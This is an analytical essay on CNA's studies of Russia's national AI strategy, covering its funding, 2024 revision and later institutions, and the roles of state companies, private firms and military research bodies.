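# CNA's Analysis of Russia's National AI Strategy and AI Sector

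## How CNA studied Russian AI and what it concluded

CNA is a US non-profit research organisation that runs the Center for Naval Analyses, a federally funded research centre for the Navy, and also works for other defence agencies. Its Russia Studies Program follows Russian military technology, strategy and decision-making, largely through Russian-language publications. From 2020 to 2022 the programme used the same approach to study artificial intelligence, publishing a regular newsletter, a report of more than 220 pages in May 2021 and a short follow-up in September 2022. These covered who was building and funding AI in Russia and what was hindering its development. Russia had approved its first National Strategy for AI in October 2019, so the analysts were studying how ministries and state companies began to carry it out.

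CNA (2025) traces its work reading Russian sources for American defence officials to studies of Soviet naval doctrine in the 1960s. AI is a newer subject. The briefing slides *AI and Autonomy in Russia* (Bendett, 2021) list it beside the programme's work on the defence industry and on how Russian leaders weigh risk and escalation. The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), which had been working since 2018 to spread AI through the Defense Department, commissioned a year-long study of Russian AI. CNA published the result with a notice that the opinions were its own and not necessarily the sponsor's.

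### From newsletters to a report

CNA first published a newsletter, roughly every two weeks. *Artificial Intelligence in Russia* (2020), the fifth issue, dated 1 July, has fourteen items on government, the military, companies and education. Each item summarises one or more Russian news stories or official notices, lists the sources with translated titles, and ends with a paragraph of CNA's commentary.

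One item reports that Rostec, the state defence conglomerate, had partnered with Zyfra, an industrial software company, on a system for Yak-130 training jet engines. The system uses data about an engine's parts to build a mathematical model of the engine and predict how it will perform in real tests. The same item cites a newspaper report on a command system that would use AI to assign forces to combat tasks. CNA's analysts cautioned that such systems were still in development and testing. Issues of this kind also included a "spotlight", a longer profile of one organisation or initiative. The July 2020 spotlight covered the Advanced Research Foundation, a state fund for high-risk defence research.

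Edmonds, Bendett and colleagues (2021) explain in *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia* that the profiles and news items in the newsletters let them work out how public, private and military organisations were related and where they needed to do more research. After more than twenty issues of the newsletter, eight authors wrote the report, using laws, product information, conference proceedings and articles from professional military journals as well as the press material.

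CNA's researchers acknowledge that their evidence is uneven. The chapter on government draws on official documents, while the military chapter, by far the longest, relies more on Russian news reports. The researchers also warn that many people who speak and write about AI in Russia may not understand the field. To guard against this, they asked colleagues at CNA's Center for Autonomy and Artificial Intelligence to help judge the technical significance of their findings, but they did not set out to write a technical review.

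Lieutenant General Michael Groen, JAIC's director, gave the study's best-known figure when he told the magazine *National Defense* that CNA had identified more than 150 AI-enabled military systems in various stages of development. The American Security Council Foundation reprinted his remarks in *Algorithmic Warfare Russia Expanding Fleet of AI-Enabled Weapons* (2021). CNA had no access to the systems' software, so the figure is best read as a count of systems that somebody in Russia had described as using AI. Manufacturers have an incentive to describe their products that way.

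The German reviewer Hildebrandt (2021) touches on the same weakness in *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia*, a review for the strategy journal *SIRIUS*. He repeats CNA's warning that Russian leaders do not usually disclose how far their military AI has come, and remarks that the report nevertheless relies on this limited information to present a wealth of early systems. He makes no stronger criticism and does not dispute any of the findings. Most of the review is an approving summary, in which he calls the overview comprehensive, highlights the leading role of state and state-linked companies, and notes that the report mentions many civilian projects but deals mainly with military ones.

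*Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia*, CNA's web page for the project, describes the report as the first major piece of US research on the subject. This is CNA's account of its own work, but it is a fair indication of how little comparable research existed in 2021.

### The close-follower judgement

Edmonds and colleagues warn against predicting either that Russia will be insignificant in AI or that it will suddenly produce an AI-enabled technology that gives it a decisive advantage over the United States. They think Russia lacks the technological base for breakthroughs but can "follow closely behind and benefit from global advances in AI".

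The argument that Russia is unlikely to make AI breakthroughs starts with money and institutions. Russia spent roughly 1 percent of GDP on research and development. Its inventors filed about 30,000 patent applications a year, compared with 515,180 in the United States in 2018. The state owned or controlled more than 70 percent of the financial system, which left little private capital for risky ventures. But Russia was also one of the few countries where local firms had held off Google and Facebook. The search company Yandex and the social network VKontakte kept majority shares of their home markets, which shows that Russia can take an idea from abroad and build a working version of it.

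CNA reproduces part of a podcast interview with Sergey Levine, a Russian-born AI professor at Berkeley, to show that nobody is likely to leap ahead in secret. Levine argued that every major result builds very closely on earlier work, so a laboratory cut off from the scientific community would be unlikely to produce one. He added that the best Russian papers appear in English, and that a secret crash programme modelled on the Manhattan Project would struggle to attract and keep the best people. The argument is sensible, but it is one scientist's opinion, and it doesn't address whether a country that reads about somebody else's breakthrough has the resources to reproduce it.

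CNA writes that Russia did little of the basic research behind the internet yet became a leader in weaponising it, and could do the same with AI. It credits this comparison to Gregory Allen, then chief of strategy and communications at JAIC, CNA's client. The comparison therefore came from the client's side rather than from the Russian-language material.

The comparison with hacking and online propaganda only partly carries over to AI. Breaking into foreign networks, or flooding them with propaganda, takes skilled people, ordinary computers and a connection. The expensive part, the network, already exists in the target countries, whose own companies pay to maintain it. Some of AI is as easy to obtain, since researchers publish papers and anyone can download an open model. But an army that wants AI must also supply its own processors to train and run models, and Russia depends on foreign makers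 for advanced ones. Jamestown Foundation's *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI* points to the irony that the anti-Western, "sovereign" AI the Kremlin wants would run most effectively on Intel and NVIDIA chips smuggled from the West.

The shortage affects some uses of AI more than others. A drone can identify a vehicle through its camera with one small processor, while a large language model needs a data centre. Later evidence supports CNA's judgement for systems that need little computing power. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar's study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, describes an incremental move towards autonomous decision-making, above all at the "tactical edge", meaning on or near the weapon. Small Wars Journal's notice of the same title (2026) summarises Russia's approach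 as applying available AI tools, testing them in combat and scaling up what works.

That is almost by definition following closely rather than leading. T2COM (2025), a US Army command, still described Russia's AI sector as lagging in December 2025. In the same month, according to the Jamestown Foundation, the Kremlin finalised an armaments programme for 2027–2036 that provides for AI in strategic nuclear forces, space systems, air defence and electronic warfare. Some of these uses may well need more computing power than a drone carries. The internet comparison gives good reason to think Russia can turn other people's inventions into weapons, but little reason to think it can do so better than countries with plenty of chips.

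### What Russian money buys

Russia still needs money to follow other countries in AI, and Edmonds and colleagues think its budgets are larger than they look in dollars. At market exchange rates, the Russian defence budget came to about $60 billion. One standard reference work put it at $45 billion, less than Britain's. Yet Russia's armed forces were vastly larger than Britain's or France's and in a higher state of readiness, so market exchange rates must have understated Russian spending.

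The report instead uses purchasing power parity (PPP), which compares spending by what the money buys at home. By this measure, Russia spent $150–180 billion on its military, about 4 percent of GDP. The United States spent about $700 billion, roughly four times as much. At exchange rates, the ratio appears to be more than ten to one. The estimate draws on earlier work by Michael Kofman, who co-wrote the report, and Richard Connolly, who wrote a PPP study of Russian military spending for CNA in 2019.

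Oil sells on a world market, so its price in Russia tends towards the price elsewhere, and the exchange rate values it reasonably well. Governments restrict trade in weapons, so weapons prices do not converge in the same way. The Russian state pays Russian factories in rubles, the factories pay Russian wages, and a tank or a missile costs far less than its Western equivalent. Converting military spending at the exchange rate therefore understates how much the Defence Ministry can buy. Rostec's military revenues for 2019 were $16.9 billion at the exchange rate but $42 billion by PPP, about two and a half times as much.

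CNA suggests considering the same correction for state spending on AI and autonomous systems, though it works best for systems that do not depend on imported technology, foreign labour or foreign components. Suppose a project costs $100 million at the exchange rate. If all of it is spent on Russian programmers and Russian parts, Rostec's multiplier makes it worth about $250 million. If half is spent on foreign processors, the multiplier applies only to the other half, and the project is worth about $175 million. Smugglers' mark-ups would reduce that further. AI is therefore a poor candidate for the full correction, because the best hardware is imported.

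The same chapter gives a second reason not to rely too heavily on the PPP figures. The Defence Ministry's main problem was that its suppliers could not deliver what it had already ordered, so extra purchasing power was not much use to it. Russian industry was good at research and prototypes but poor at serial production, typically because one supplier fell behind on an essential component and held up everybody else. Perhaps 5 percent of the defence budget rolled over unspent each year.

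### Work since the 2021 report

In September 2022, seven months into the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, analysts who had worked on the report revisited it in CNA's *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia* (2022), a five-page paper subtitled *A Year's Reflection*. They called the outlook for Russian progress in AI and autonomy "bleak". They wrote that emigration and sanctions had made an already difficult task harder, that most of Russia's research partnerships with leading countries had collapsed, and that its commercial or academic AI would take much longer to match that of the United States or China, if it ever did. They had found no sign in open sources that Russian forces were using AI in Ukraine, though they noted that AI is hard to detect from outside. They also reported that the government was still pursuing AI. The Defence Ministry had just created an AI department, and a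 National AI Center had opened that month. The paper is weaker evidence than the 2021 report because the analysts offered it as reflections and chose not to cite sources. It still changes the earlier judgement, because Russia's ability to follow the leading countries closely had depended on access to foreign partners, most of which it had now lost.

The newsletters appear to have stopped at about the same time. They had continued after the report they were meant to inform came out, with issue 23, CNA's *AI and Autonomy in Russia* (2021), dated 8 October 2021. The last numbered issue seems to be 45, CNA's *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia* (2022), dated 7 September 2022. A day later, CNA published a special issue, *Translations of Russian Military Journal Articles on War, AI, and Autonomy* (2022), with three articles that Russian authors had written since the invasion, including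 one on how the law should regulate military AI. CNA does not seem to have announced an end to the series.

Since then, CNA's public work has covered Russian AI only as part of other subjects. In a study for the State Department's arms control bureau, Chesnut, Ditter and colleagues (2023) examined how AI could raise or lower nuclear risk, covering Russia, the United States and China. Petersen, Schwartz and Rosa-Hernandez (2025) read Russian military journals and concluded that three years of war had changed the country's strategic thinking very little. Most Russian military thinkers held that their concepts had been right all along and looked to AI, new uncrewed systems and better tactics to make those concepts work, a mixture Petersen and colleagues call "confirmation bias and technological fetishism". This is consistent with the CSIS findings on drones, because an army can adopt new tools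 quickly at the front while its theorists go on defending the old doctrine. Neither CNA study updates the 2021 map of institutions, and no public successor to it seems to have appeared by late 2026.

Readers can easily get a different impression, because CNA's analysts also write for other outlets. CNA's *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia*, an archived version of the project page, lists articles by Samuel Bendett, Kofman and others in *Defense One*, *War on the Rocks* and elsewhere. Bendett is the most likely source of confusion because he has several affiliations. *Russia Technology Expert Says Ukraine's Drone War Erased the Front Line* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), lists him as an adviser to CNA's Russia Studies Program, an adjunct senior fellow at CNAS and a senior associate at CSIS. CNAS also published his long paper on Russian military AI, *The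 Role of AI in Russia's Confrontation with the West* (2024). In it he returns to a difficulty that CNA's analysts had met in 2022, which is that the Defence Ministry talks a great deal about AI in combat, but it is often hard to tell whether it has used any.

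## The national strategy, its budget and its revisions

Edmonds and colleagues used Russian decrees and programmes to trace how a list of conference recommendations from March 2018 had grown by August 2020 into an AI programme with a budget. In Russia's planning system, the president sets goals by decree, the government turns them into national programmes that run for several years, and each programme consists of federal projects with their own budgets, targets and schedules. The National Strategy of 2019 is a planning document that guides these programmes and projects but has no budget of its own.

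### From a conference to a federal project

The Defence Ministry started the process in March 2018, when it held a conference with the science ministry and the Russian Academy of Sciences. The participants drew up ten recommendations, including an annual AI conference, an AI infrastructure, a system for training specialists, and a consortium to unite the government's work on big data and AI. The recommendations centred on government action and did not mention private companies.

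Two months later Putin signed a decree on national development goals through 2024. It made digitising the economy a presidential priority and called for flexible regulation of digital technology, including AI. The government responded with 13 national programmes. One of them, the Digital Economy programme of December 2018, was meant to raise Russia's public and private spending on digital development from 1.9 percent of GDP to 5.1 percent by 2024. It had six areas until AI became the seventh in 2020.

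Under this programme the government asked Sber, the state-controlled bank that also drafted the later AI documents, for a roadmap on AI and neurotechnologies. The roadmap came out in October 2019 and divided AI into subfields such as speech recognition and computer vision, with estimates of how much funding each would need from the state budget and from other sources.

The National Strategy followed the same month. Putin set out three broad aims in the decree that approved it, *On the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Federation* (2019): a better quality of life, national security and the rule of law, and a competitive economy with a leading world position in AI. The strategy also contains the first definition of AI in Russian law, which describes it as a set of technological solutions that can simulate human cognitive functions, including learning by itself and finding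 solutions without a predetermined algorithm. AI's results on specific tasks must be "at least comparable to the results of human intellectual activity".

A program that only recognises faces can count as AI because the definition refers to "specific tasks". The strategy treats general intelligence separately, as a goal for basic research. The definition covers software, computing infrastructure and data processing, so an official could reasonably describe a new data centre as an investment in AI.

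Most of the strategy's targets had dates but no numbers. By 2024 Russia was to have "significantly" more people with AI expertise, and by 2030 no shortage of them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that published an English translation of the strategy, criticised its vague measures of progress and its lack of a budget or means of enforcement. It also noted that the strategy left out military uses, although the armed forces were pursuing them. Carnegie, a think tank, doubted that Russia would become a world leader in AI, because it lagged far behind and had little venture capital, but thought it might lead locally in particular areas.

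CSET's criticism holds for the strategy itself, but the decree left the numbers to later documents. It required the government to write an action plan with target values for 2024 and 2030, and to approve an AI federal project by 15 December 2019. The government approved the project in August 2020, about eight months late. According to Edmonds and colleagues, the project added funding, performance measures and a schedule.

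### What happened to the money

Sber's first estimate was far larger than any sum the government later announced for the federal project. Edmonds and colleagues collected the following figures.

| Date | Plan | Total (billion rubles) | State budget share (billion rubles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | AI roadmap, through 2024 | 392 | 57 |
| Before August 2020 | First proposal for the AI federal project | 128.4 | no figure |
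| August 2020 | Federal project, explanatory note | about 36 | 22.5 |
| December 2020 | Federal project, as announced to Putin | 86.5 | 24.6 |

The roadmap's total of 392 billion was three times the figure in its first draft. Sber, which drafted the roadmap, expected the state to pay about 15 percent and the remaining 335 billion to come from other sources. Ten months later, the total for the federal project was less than a tenth of the roadmap's.

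In December, Dmitry Chernyshenko, the deputy prime minister in charge of the project, told Putin that it would receive 86.5 billion rubles, or a little over $1 billion at the time. Sber's promised 55 billion accounted for the whole of this apparent recovery in funding, while the federal contribution had risen by only 2.1 billion since August. Sber expected to earn a good deal from AI, so it might have spent much of that money anyway.

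The two named contributions add up to 79.6 billion, which leaves 6.9 billion that CNA does not explain. Other sources outside the budget probably supplied it. *National strategy*, a page on a test copy of the government's AI portal, puts the project's funding at 24.1 billion rubles from the budget and 5.1 billion from elsewhere. The 5.1 billion cannot include Sber's 55 billion, so the government may have counted the bank's money in its announcements but not in the project's formal budget.

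CNA also doubted delivery because the Digital Economy programme could not spend the money it already had. Russian officials track "budget execution", the share of allocated money that a programme spends. At the end of 2019 the figure for Digital Economy was 53.6 percent, the lowest of any national project. In the first nine months of 2020 it was 20.6 percent of the year's allocation. Agencies often spend heavily at the end of the year, so the nine-month figure may exaggerate the problem, but the 2019 figure covers a full year. Russian press articles blamed poor management and the lack of an overall concept for the programme, problems that a larger budget would not have fixed.

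The pandemic made matters worse. In July 2020 Putin moved the deadline for the national goals from 2024 to 2030, saying that Russia had to "proceed from reality", and the Finance Ministry proposed cutting most government spending by 10 percent.

CNA probably misstates the proposed cut to Digital Economy. Edmonds and colleagues write that the draft budget may have reduced the programme's funding from almost 2 trillion rubles to 92.1 billion. But according to the Russian headline in their footnote, the budget might be cut *by* 92 billion, or about 5 percent instead of 95 percent. They then give 550 billion as the programme's funding in the final budget law and call this a more modest cut. That law covered only 2021 to 2023, so the figure may not be comparable with the 2 trillion either. The execution figures alone are still enough to support doubts about delivery.

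In December 2020 the digital ministry listed AI projects for four ministries and three other government departments, including a chatbot for the trade ministry and image analysis to help the emergencies ministry detect natural disasters. Each agency's digitisation might cost tens of billions of rubles, as much as the entire federal contribution to the AI project. CNA also predicted that some agencies with access to such sums would lack the experts to carry out their plans, guard their territory against rivals, engage in rent-seeking and overstate their progress to win more money. CNA based this forecast on how Russian bureaucracies usually work and offers no case of an AI project where it had already happened, but the forecast is still a good reason to treat official results with some care.

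### Sandboxes and medical data

The government also tried to help AI developers by relaxing the law. Russia's first regulatory sandbox, created under law 123-FZ, came into effect in Moscow on 1 July 2020. A regulatory sandbox lets approved participants test a technology for a limited time even where the test would break existing rules. This one applied only to AI and was to last five years.

Law 258-FZ extended the idea to the whole country and to other digital technologies from January 2021, initially for only three years. A company applies to the Ministry of Economic Development, which reviews the proposal and passes it to the ministry responsible for the company's industry. The first projects chosen included robotic hotels, cargo drones and commercial self-driving cars. The developer of a driverless taxi, for example, might need to apply because ordinary traffic law assumes that a vehicle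 has a driver.

The Moscow law caused more argument because it also amended Russia's law on personal data, allowing developers to process anonymised health data without the patient's consent. The bill's drafters argued that AI needs very large amounts of data and that asking permission for every record would slow development. Critics replied that people would lose control of their information, and that a leak of biometric data cannot be undone because people can't change their face or fingerprints as they can a password.

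Anonymising records partly addresses this objection, but less so in Russia than elsewhere. Edmonds and colleagues note that anyone could already buy Russians' call records, phone locations and air travel records cheaply on the black market. A buyer could compare these with the dates and places in an anonymised medical file and sometimes work out whose it was.

### Policy under sanctions

By September 2022, Western sanctions had replaced the pandemic as the main obstacle. CNA's analysts wrote in a short follow-up paper that without Western hardware and software, the Russian government would struggle even to replace and upgrade its computers, let alone add AI. The state had responded by taking a larger role in private industry and looking for other sources of microelectronics.

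The government had nevertheless continued its legal work on AI. It had created more regulatory sandboxes for driverless transport and delivery, and was preparing large anonymised datasets for companies to use. Officials and companies had together produced draft standards for big data and a code of AI ethics. This work may have moved faster than the rest of the programme because it requires few advanced chips.

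The National AI Center, which the government launched that month, was meant to put the strategy into practice. It was to monitor the main indicators of AI development, review regulation and give expert support to companies and public bodies. CNA had reported on a similar idea a year earlier, when its October 2021 newsletter covered a new AI Analytical Center that would focus on "operationalizing" the strategy, according to the Naval Postgraduate School's *AI and Autonomy in Russia Update*. A monitoring centre fills part of the gap that CSET had identified in 2019. But the tasks CNA lists do not include control over ministries' budgets, so the centre could report a missed target but do little about it.

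CNA's published analysis of the strategy appears to end here. The account of later revisions below is based on Russian documents, news reports and other analysts' work.

### The 2024 revision

The National Strategy required amendments every three years, so a revision was due in October 2022. That December, a legal database's copy of the Russian text, *О развитии искусственного интеллекта в Российской Федерации* (2019), still showed no changes. In November 2023, according to Interfax's *Putin to endorse AI development strategy shortly*, Putin announced a new edition that would call for more research on generative AI and large language models. He signed it as Decree No. 124 on 15 February 2024, sixteen months after the revision was due.

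The decree made about 40 pages of changes. According to TASS, the Russian state news agency, the revised strategy acknowledges new difficulties caused by the "restrictive measures" of unfriendly countries and lists shortages of computing capacity, skilled people and innovative research. The decree also replaced many of the vague goals with numerical targets. The table below compares the two versions, with figures for the revision from TASS and Bondar's study for CSIS (2026).

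| Area | 2019 version | 2024 version, for 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists | "Significant" growth by 2024, no shortage by 2030 | 15,500 graduates a year, against about 3,000 in 2022; basic AI skills for 80% of the workforce |
| Computing power | New data centres by 2024, and Russian processors as good as foreign ones | 1 exaflop of capacity, against 0.073 |
| Adoption | More organisations and public bodies using AI | High readiness for AI in 95% of priority industries |
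| Public trust | Public information, with no target | 80% of citizens, against 55% in 2022 |

The computing target of one exaflop, or a billion billion calculations a second, is nearly fourteen times the earlier capacity. It differs in kind from the 2019 target, which was for Russian processors to match the world's best within five years. *Russia Updates National AI Strategy* (Werner, 2024) notes that by 2024 the decree named dependence on imported hardware among the country's problems. The revision still supports domestic electronics, but Russia could in principle reach one exaflop with foreign chips.

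Public trust in AI was a concern before the revision. Edmonds and colleagues cite polls in which the share of Russians with a negative attitude to AI rose from 12 percent to 20 percent in the first half of 2020. The government then planned a media campaign to reach 33 million people and an index of trust in AI. The revision made trust an official target, although the measured level will depend heavily on how pollsters word the question.

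The adoption target has a similar difficulty, because it depends on how "high readiness" is defined. The Higher School of Economics (HSE) in Moscow reported that the government would begin surveying organisations and public authorities on 19 August 2024, six months after the decree, and would use the answers to calculate the strategy's indicators.

Estimates of the AI market's value also depend on definitions. The revision aims to raise the annual value of services in developing and running AI from 12 billion rubles in 2022 to 60 billion in 2030. Yet according to Interfax's *Russia to spend over 5 bln rubles to support development of AI*, Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin had put the Russian AI market at almost 650 billion rubles in 2022. That is more than fifty times the revision's figure for the same year, presumably because his figure covers a much wider range of products and companies.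 It is also more than ten times the 2030 target, so comparing the two could suggest that Russia had met the target before the government set it.

Bondar's CSIS study interprets the revised strategy as a turn towards applied AI. The strategy names the United States and China as the leading countries. In Bondar's view, it presents Russia as adapting foreign models for industry, government and the military rather than competing with those two countries in frontier research. CNA made a similar prediction in 2021.

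### Budgets, results and new institutions since 2024

In May 2024 Putin issued a new decree setting national goals for 2030, with an outlook to 2036. According to Bondar, the decree named AI among the technologies most important for Russia's competitiveness and set a target of spending at least 2 percent of GDP on research and development, roughly double the level in CNA's report.

A new national project, Data Economy, planned for 2025 to 2030, replaced the Digital Economy programme. Putin's February decree had set a deadline of 1 July 2024 for including AI in the new project. *Что принесёт нам нацпроект Экономика данных* (Шуклин, 2024), a presentation for Russia's Big Data Association, shows AI as one component of the project alongside cybersecurity, quantum technology, cloud computing and several others.

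Federal funding for AI remained small for a country that wants to be among the leaders, even allowing for the greater purchasing power of rubles spent at home. Mishustin promised 5.2 billion rubles for 2024, about $57 million at the exchange rate of early that year. Comparable federal totals for 2025 and 2026 are hard to find. The government expects companies to pay for most of the expansion. Bondar reports a target of 850 billion rubles a year in corporate AI investment by 2030, up from 123 billion.

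The best official results are in research. In *В 2024 году публикации по теме «Искусственный интеллект» превысили контрольные значения*, the science ministry reported that Russian researchers had published 165 AI articles in top-quartile journals in 2024, against a plan of 90. They also presented 111 papers at the highest-rated conferences. Russia's h-index in AI reached 78, meaning that 78 Russian papers had at least 78 citations each, against a planned 56.

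These are real gains, but the plan was probably too easy, since researchers beat it by more than 80 percent. The revised strategy calls for 450 papers a year at top conferences by 2030, about four times the 2024 figure if the ministry is counting the same conferences. Publication counts are also weak evidence of whether factories and hospitals are using AI, which was the main purpose of a programme for the economy.

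The institutions changed again on 26 February 2026, when Putin created a commission to coordinate AI work among federal bodies, the central bank and the regions, according to TASS's *Putin establishes presidential commission on AI development*. Bondar describes the commission and a planned National AI Headquarters above the ministries as a move to concentrate authority over how Russia uses AI. She contrasts this with the government's soft approach to regulation, in which officials preferred experiments to hurried legislation.

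Three months after her study appeared, Russia had a law on large AI models. Interfax (2026) reported in July that it applied to programs that can perform many intellectual tasks at a human level and have at least one billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. That threshold is low by current standards, since models of that size can run on a phone. The law also created two special categories, "sovereign" and "national" models, with rules on where their data is processed.

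On 26 November 2026, at Sber's annual AI conference, Putin proposed updating the strategy again, with a horizon of 2036, and approving a national action plan, according to Sputnik's *普京提议更新面向2036年的国家人工智能战略* (2026). According to Xinhua's Moscow correspondent, 栾 (2026), in *普京：俄需更新2036年前人工智能国家战略*, Putin wanted phones sold with a menu that lets users choose an AI model, including Russian ones. He also proposed legal limits on what AI agents may do without human control, and partnerships between the state and private investors to build data centres and connect them to the grid faster. He still spoke of Russia taking a leading position in AI. As of early December, the update was a proposal and the 2024 version remained in force.

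## State companies, private firms and military research bodies

The Russian government left much of its AI strategy to state-owned companies. Edmonds and colleagues describe the country's AI sector as clusters of linked activity in government, state corporations, the armed forces, universities and private firms, with Sber, Rostec and the oil company Gazprom Neft in the lead. Yandex, Russia's largest technology company, is privately owned and played a smaller part in policy. The Defence Ministry built up its own research bodies.

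CNA writes that the "vast majority" of Russian AI research and development takes place in state-owned firms, but gives no figure. It also counts Lukoil, a private oil company, as state-owned.

### Sber

Sber, a bank, drafted the main AI policy documents, promised its own money for the projects in them and built AI products to sell. *Russia's Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Petrella, Miller and Cooper, 2021), on which CNA's account of these companies relies heavily, gives several reasons for choosing a bank for this job.

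One reason for choosing Sber was its reputation. The bank was known for its Soviet-style bureaucracy until German Gref, a former economy minister close to Putin, took over in 2007. Many Russians credit his spending on technology with making it efficient. By 2020 its in-house software company had 11,500 employees, and the bank had trained more than 35,000 of its staff in AI skills. The Kremlin apparently hoped that other state bodies would follow its example. Sber was also loyal. Petrella and colleagues add that some officials may have wanted a bank in charge to stop the security services and the military from dominating AI investment. This is plausible, but they cite no evidence for it.

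Sber had its own reasons to accept. In February 2020 it offered 112 billion rubles towards a revised version of the AI roadmap, but it planned to spend almost 55 billion of that on AI for its own business, which would still count towards the national total. Some of the rest reached other firms. Sber and an American venture fund ran a training programme for start-ups, which chose seven winners from more than 800 entries. Sber also set up a joint venture that sells self-driving systems for farm machinery.

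In September 2020 Sber dropped the word "bank" from its logo and launched a family of voice assistants. In December it announced plans for Russia's first AI research institute. That same month, according to Edmonds and colleagues, Putin warned Gref that Sber was primarily a bank. Sber seems to have kept its position despite the warning, since Putin has continued to announce policy at its annual AI conference.

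### Yandex and the AI-Russia Alliance

In the United States and China, governments work with private technology companies such as Microsoft and Tencent. Yandex was the nearest Russian equivalent. Its voice assistant, Alice, had 77 percent of the Russian market, and by February 2020 its self-driving cars had covered two million miles, compared with 20 million for Google's sister company Waymo. But Putin had hinted that the Americans who helped found Yandex and still sat on its board were agents of foreign influence.

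Petrella and colleagues describe how the Kremlin gained a hold over Yandex in 2019. A bill in parliament would have limited foreign ownership of "key internet resources" to 20 percent. Yandex was registered in the Netherlands, so it would have had to change its owners or stop operating in Russia. In November, Yandex agreed to set up a "public interest foundation" that would represent the Kremlin's interests. The foundation received two seats on the board and the power to block any sale of more than 10 percent of the shares. Parliament then dropped the bill.

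By that time the government had already approved Sber's AI roadmap and the National Strategy. Yandex had helped to write the strategy, but Sber was in charge. Yandex had not applied to draft a roadmap for any technology, which Petrella and colleagues take as a sign that its relations with the Kremlin kept it from taking part. That may be right, but Yandex may also have decided that writing a state plan wasn't worth its time.

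Yandex did join the AI-Russia Alliance, which Gref announced in the same month as the restructuring. The other members were Sber, Gazprom Neft, the internet company Mail.ru, the telecoms company MTS and the Russian Direct Investment Fund, a state investor. The alliance was meant to encourage companies to work together on AI under the economy ministry's supervision, but Petrella and colleagues found little visible cooperation a year later. Sber and Yandex had meanwhile become rivals. They had broken up their joint ventures, and Yandex had tried to buy a private bank.

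The alliance was more effective as a lobby. It helped persuade the government to create regulatory sandboxes, and CNA credits it with giving officials useful feedback. Its influence has since grown. Bondar reports that it co-wrote the August 2025 draft of a framework for AI regulation up to 2030, and that as a result the draft favours what companies want, especially access to data and less liability for harm.

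### Rostec's two roles

In one chapter, Edmonds and colleagues name Rostec as a leader of Russian AI, and in another they write that it has no official role in AI development. Both can be true because the first statement is about what Rostec builds and the second is about policy. The government put Rostec in charge of the roadmaps for 5G, blockchain and the internet of things, and gave AI to Sber. Rostec does not seem to have objected, since its subsidiaries competed to draft six technology roadmaps but none entered the competition for AI, according to Petrella and colleagues.

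Yet some of Rostec's roughly 800 entities use or invest in AI. One subsidiary uses it to find defects in steel. In 2018 another bought 12.5 percent of NtechLab, a start-up that makes facial recognition software, and a Rostec executive became head of NtechLab's board, giving the start-up capital and connections. The city of Moscow, which has more than 100,000 surveillance cameras, uses NtechLab's software for police investigations and used it to enforce quarantine during the pandemic.

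Petrella and colleagues conclude that AI was not Rostec's main priority, partly because the company's public statements mentioned other technologies just as often. Better evidence is hard to find because Rostec does not publish what it spends on each technology. But a defence company has reasons to publicise some of its work and keep quiet about the rest, so its statements are a poor guide to its spending.

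### ARF, ERA and the Defence Ministry

The Advanced Research Foundation (ARF), the state's defence research fund, was founded in October 2012. In March 2018 it proposed that Russian work on AI focus on four areas: image recognition, speech recognition, control of autonomous systems, and maintenance and logistics for weapons throughout their service life. Most of this work also has civilian uses. For example, a program that predicts when an engine will need repair works much the same way in an airliner as in a military aircraft.

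ERA, the Defence Ministry's research town at Anapa on the Black Sea, opened in 2018. Young officers work there alongside civilian technology organisations. The ministry made ERA its main centre for AI research and testing in 2019 and opened an AI laboratory there in 2020, two years after a ministry conference recommended one. ERA also hosts a yearly conference on military robotics and works with ARF on AI and autonomous systems.

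ARF's Marker, an uncrewed ground vehicle, shows how a state fund can bring other organisations into military research. ARF designed it as a modular test bed rather than a finished product, so developers can try different neural networks and other components on the same machine. Edmonds and colleagues write that this lets public and private companies build relationships with the Defence Ministry. A small firm, for instance, could show officers its navigation program working without building its own vehicle.

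State institutes and universities do related research. GosNIIAS, a state aviation institute, develops neural networks for military ground vehicles, and Southern Federal University in Rostov-on-Don has built a control system for groups of robots. ARF also works directly with state firms. It developed Vityaz with the navy and Rubin, a state design bureau. Vityaz is an uncrewed submersible that reached the bottom of the Mariana Trench in May 2020.

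CNA judged that direct cooperation between civilians and the military was "relatively low", with only some universities, such as Southern Federal, working with the ministry. CNA did not measure this cooperation, and its appendix includes another example, an AI centre at Voronezh State University that opened in 2018 with support from a Rostec company. But the ministry itself was calling for closer links in 2020. CNA could not tell whether any private companies were joining the military effort, and thought some might be unwilling. Firms with foreign customers or suppliers had good reason to stay away, because defence work could expose them to sanctions.

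### Does state leadership weaken innovation?

CNA and Petrella et al. both think that Russia's reliance on state companies will hold back its AI. But CNA takes much of its account from Petrella et al.'s paper, which in turn cites CNA's newsletter, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the two sources were independent.

CNA quotes an analyst at the Gaidar Institute, an economic research centre in Moscow, who warned that direct subsidies would encourage rent-seeking, in which companies put their effort into winning subsidies instead of improving their products. CNA also cites a survey from the institute's yearbook, which found that state support reached 72 percent of large companies, 45 percent of medium-sized ones and 42 percent of small ones, and that 39 percent of start-ups were disappointed with it. These figures are consistent with small firms' complaints that the system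 favoured big companies, but they do not show rent-seeking. Large companies have staff who can fill in applications, and a firm that takes a grant may use it well. CNA also does not say that the survey was limited to AI companies.

Weak competition is a more convincing problem. Petrella and colleagues write that state companies are, with a few exceptions, less productive than private ones. In their best example, Gazprom Neft expected an AI program for planning oilfields to raise profits at the fields by 11 percent. Around the same time, the government proposed tax changes that would cost Gazprom Neft and two of its competitors between 8 and 21 percent of their core earnings, while benefiting Rosneft, whose head is a close ally of Putin. The percentages measure different things, but a manager comparing them might reasonably decide to spend money on lobbying before AI.

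Political risk is the other worry. In June 2020 the authorities arrested Alexander Povalko, the head of the state-backed Russian Venture Company, on fraud charges. Edmonds and colleagues think such cases could discourage innovators. Private investors were no safer. The head of Baring Vostok, one of Russia's largest private equity firms, was under house arrest on a charge that Petrella and colleagues call politically motivated. The danger seems to come more from Russian courts and politics than from state ownership. CNA found AI firms better protected from corruption than most businesses, because they were small, worked largely online and needed few premises or licences.

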